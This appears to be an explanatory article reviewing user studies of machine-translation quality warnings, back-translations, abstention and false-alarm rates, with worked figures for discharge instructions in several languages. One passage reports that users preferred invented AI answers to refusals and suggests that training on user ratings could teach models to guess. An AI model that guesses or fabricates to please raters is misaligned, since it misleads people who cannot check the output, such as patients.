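Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because participants often paid to replace whatever was highlighted and spent too much for the errors they prevented. The highlights were probably better than a real tool's, since the estimator could compare each translation with a correct English version.

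With the transcript, participants who knew some French could check for themselves whether the software had misheard a word. Those with intermediate French gained most, while those with only basic French scored slightly lower with the transcript than without it. Fluent speakers did best with no help, perhaps because they listened less carefully when they had the transcript. These subgroups had only four to seven people each.

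### Confidence without better translations

A back-translation can also reassure people without improving what they send. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers fill in web forms, such as a hotel booking, with requests that software translated into Czech or Estonian. The software could show a back-translation, highlight English words whose translation looked doubtful, or suggest other wordings, in combinations that varied from form to form. Users could reword their English as often as they liked, then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the translations on the same scale.

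Across 2,486 completed forms, the back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but didn't significantly improve quality. Average confidence was 4.15 with only a back-translation and 2.84 with only highlights, but average quality was nearly the same, at 4.24 and 4.13. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality, at 0.14.

Rewording sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. One user changed "English" to "English language" in "I teach my son English", after which the Czech no longer used the word for an Englishman. Another replaced "has expired" with "out of date", and the Czech became worse. When users had only a back-translation, rewording brought the translation 0.33 points closer to their English, but it also moved their English 0.24 points away from the request they were supposed to make, which offset much of the gain.

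This result is compatible with the experiments with physicians and neighbours. Those participants could reject a translation, while the people filling in forms were trying to produce one. Most of the translations were also good from the start, so there was little room to improve them and much of the extra confidence was justified.

Feedback from an actual reader lowered people's confidence instead. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests to a Portuguese speaker, for example about symptoms or a taxi, and one of four systems translated each recording. The speakers couldn't read the translation but rated its usability from 1 to 5. They rated it again after learning how well a Portuguese reader had answered questions about it.

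Average ratings fell by 0.19 points for white Americans, 0.20 for Black Americans and 0.40 for Hindi speakers. The Hindi speakers had probably received worse translations, so their larger drop was at least partly justified. Ratings also varied more, which suggests that people were telling good translations from bad ones rather than just trusting all of them less. An app can't give this kind of feedback on the spot, because it takes a reader and a bilingual person to check the answers.

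*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who knew only one of the two languages relied too much on faulty translations, but reconsidered after experiencing the effects of the errors. A short exercise with known mistakes might therefore prepare users for warnings better than a general notice that translations can be wrong.

### A blank instead of a translation

Users can't mistakenly rely on a translation that a tool withholds, but they may dislike the tool for withholding it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied this reaction with general questions, not translation. Their 599 participants each rated 18 responses from an AI system, some correct and some invented. Depending on the group, participants also saw no refusals, a few or many, and the system either explained its refusals or didn't.

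Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated invented answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Giving a reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did.

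Users may therefore give a translation tool little credit for abstaining. The preference for any answer over none could be even stronger in translation, because people who can't read the source are less likely to notice that a fluent sentence is wrong. Satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit, though. A patient may be annoyed at not getting a discharge sheet in their language, but that is better than taking the wrong dose. Training models on user ratings could teach them to guess, as benchmarks without a penalty for errors do.

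The next table compares the formats by what people did with bad and good translations.

| Format | Bad translations | Good translations |
|---|---|---|
| Label based on a score | Physicians stopped fewer than with a back-translation | Physicians judged them better than with a back-translation |
| Highlights | Little change for people who couldn't read them; editors fixed more planted errors | Little change for people who couldn't read them |
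| Back-translation | People stopped more | Neighbours approved more; physicians did worse than with a label |
| Question table | People stopped more | People approved more |
| Plain-language note | People stopped more | People approved slightly fewer |
| Blank | Nobody can use those withheld | Users lose any that the tool withholds by mistake |

For someone who can't read the target language, the question table has the best results so far, but they come from one experiment with 20 sentences. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining a quality score with a back-translation, since each helped with different translations, but they didn't test the combination.

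### False alarms and silence

Warnings can fail in two ways. If most of them are false, people stop paying attention to them. If people take the absence of a warning as a sign that the translation is correct, they trust the errors that the tool misses.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 translations, 20 of which are seriously wrong. Its detector catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

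True alarms: 20 × 0.80 = 16

False alarms: 980 × 0.10 = 98

The user sees 114 warnings, and six out of seven are false. Good translations outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so a detector that seems accurate still produces many false alarms if it flags even a small share of the good ones.

Whether these warnings are worth heeding depends on how much harm a mistranslation could cause. At the earlier costs for discharge sheets, human translations of all 114 would cost $5,700 and prevent $160,000 of harm. For restaurant menus, the same warnings would mostly be a nuisance.

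The calculation assumes that people act on every warning. If they tire of false alarms and ignore half the warnings, the number of serious errors that get through rises from 4 to 12. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with the help of an LLM, some participants said that the AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, which made them less willing to rely on it. Others didn't understand where the certainty came from, and 21 participants checked nothing even though they were given information about uncertainty.

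A developer can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer translations, but then the tool misses more errors. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 1% of the good translations and catches half of the bad ones. The user then sees about 20 warnings, half of them correct, but the tool misses 10 serious errors instead of 4.

How useful it is for a system to abstain depends on how often its translations are wrong. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google Translate in which 2% of sentences from discharge instructions carried a risk of significant harm when translated into Spanish, and 8% when translated into Chinese. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* examined longer sections of text and found errors that could affect a patient's care in 7% of AI-translated sections in Spanish, 41% in Vietnamese, 52% in Chinese and 92% in Somali.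 Professional translations had such errors in only 13% of the Somali sections.

The next table shows the original detector applied to four of these rates, on the generous assumption that it works equally well in every language.

| Seriously wrong, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Errors missed | Error rate without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 64 | 92 | 16 | 1.9% |
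| 520 | 416 | 48 | 104 | 19% |
| 920 | 736 | 8 | 184 | 72% |

In the last row, nearly every warning is correct, which gives users reason to trust the detector, but 72% of the translations without a warning are seriously wrong. Someone who had learned to rely on the tool in Spanish, where translations without a warning are usually fine, would be badly misled in Somali.

The experiments give some hints about how this happens. When the estimator found no errors, the participants with highlights in Ki and colleagues' study saw a message that the AI "did not detect any errors". This is true even if the translation is wrong, but it is easy to read as a guarantee. One of the errors planted for the professional editors was an added passage that XCOMET failed to mark. All six editors without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with XCOMET's highlights did. Those with highlights may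 have been checking unmarked text less carefully. This is only one example, though, and with another error that XCOMET missed, the editors with its highlights did slightly better than those without.

An unmarked translation is less likely to mislead people if the tool states how often unmarked translations in that language are wrong. If the rate is near 72%, marking individual translations makes little sense, and the tool should warn about the whole language instead.
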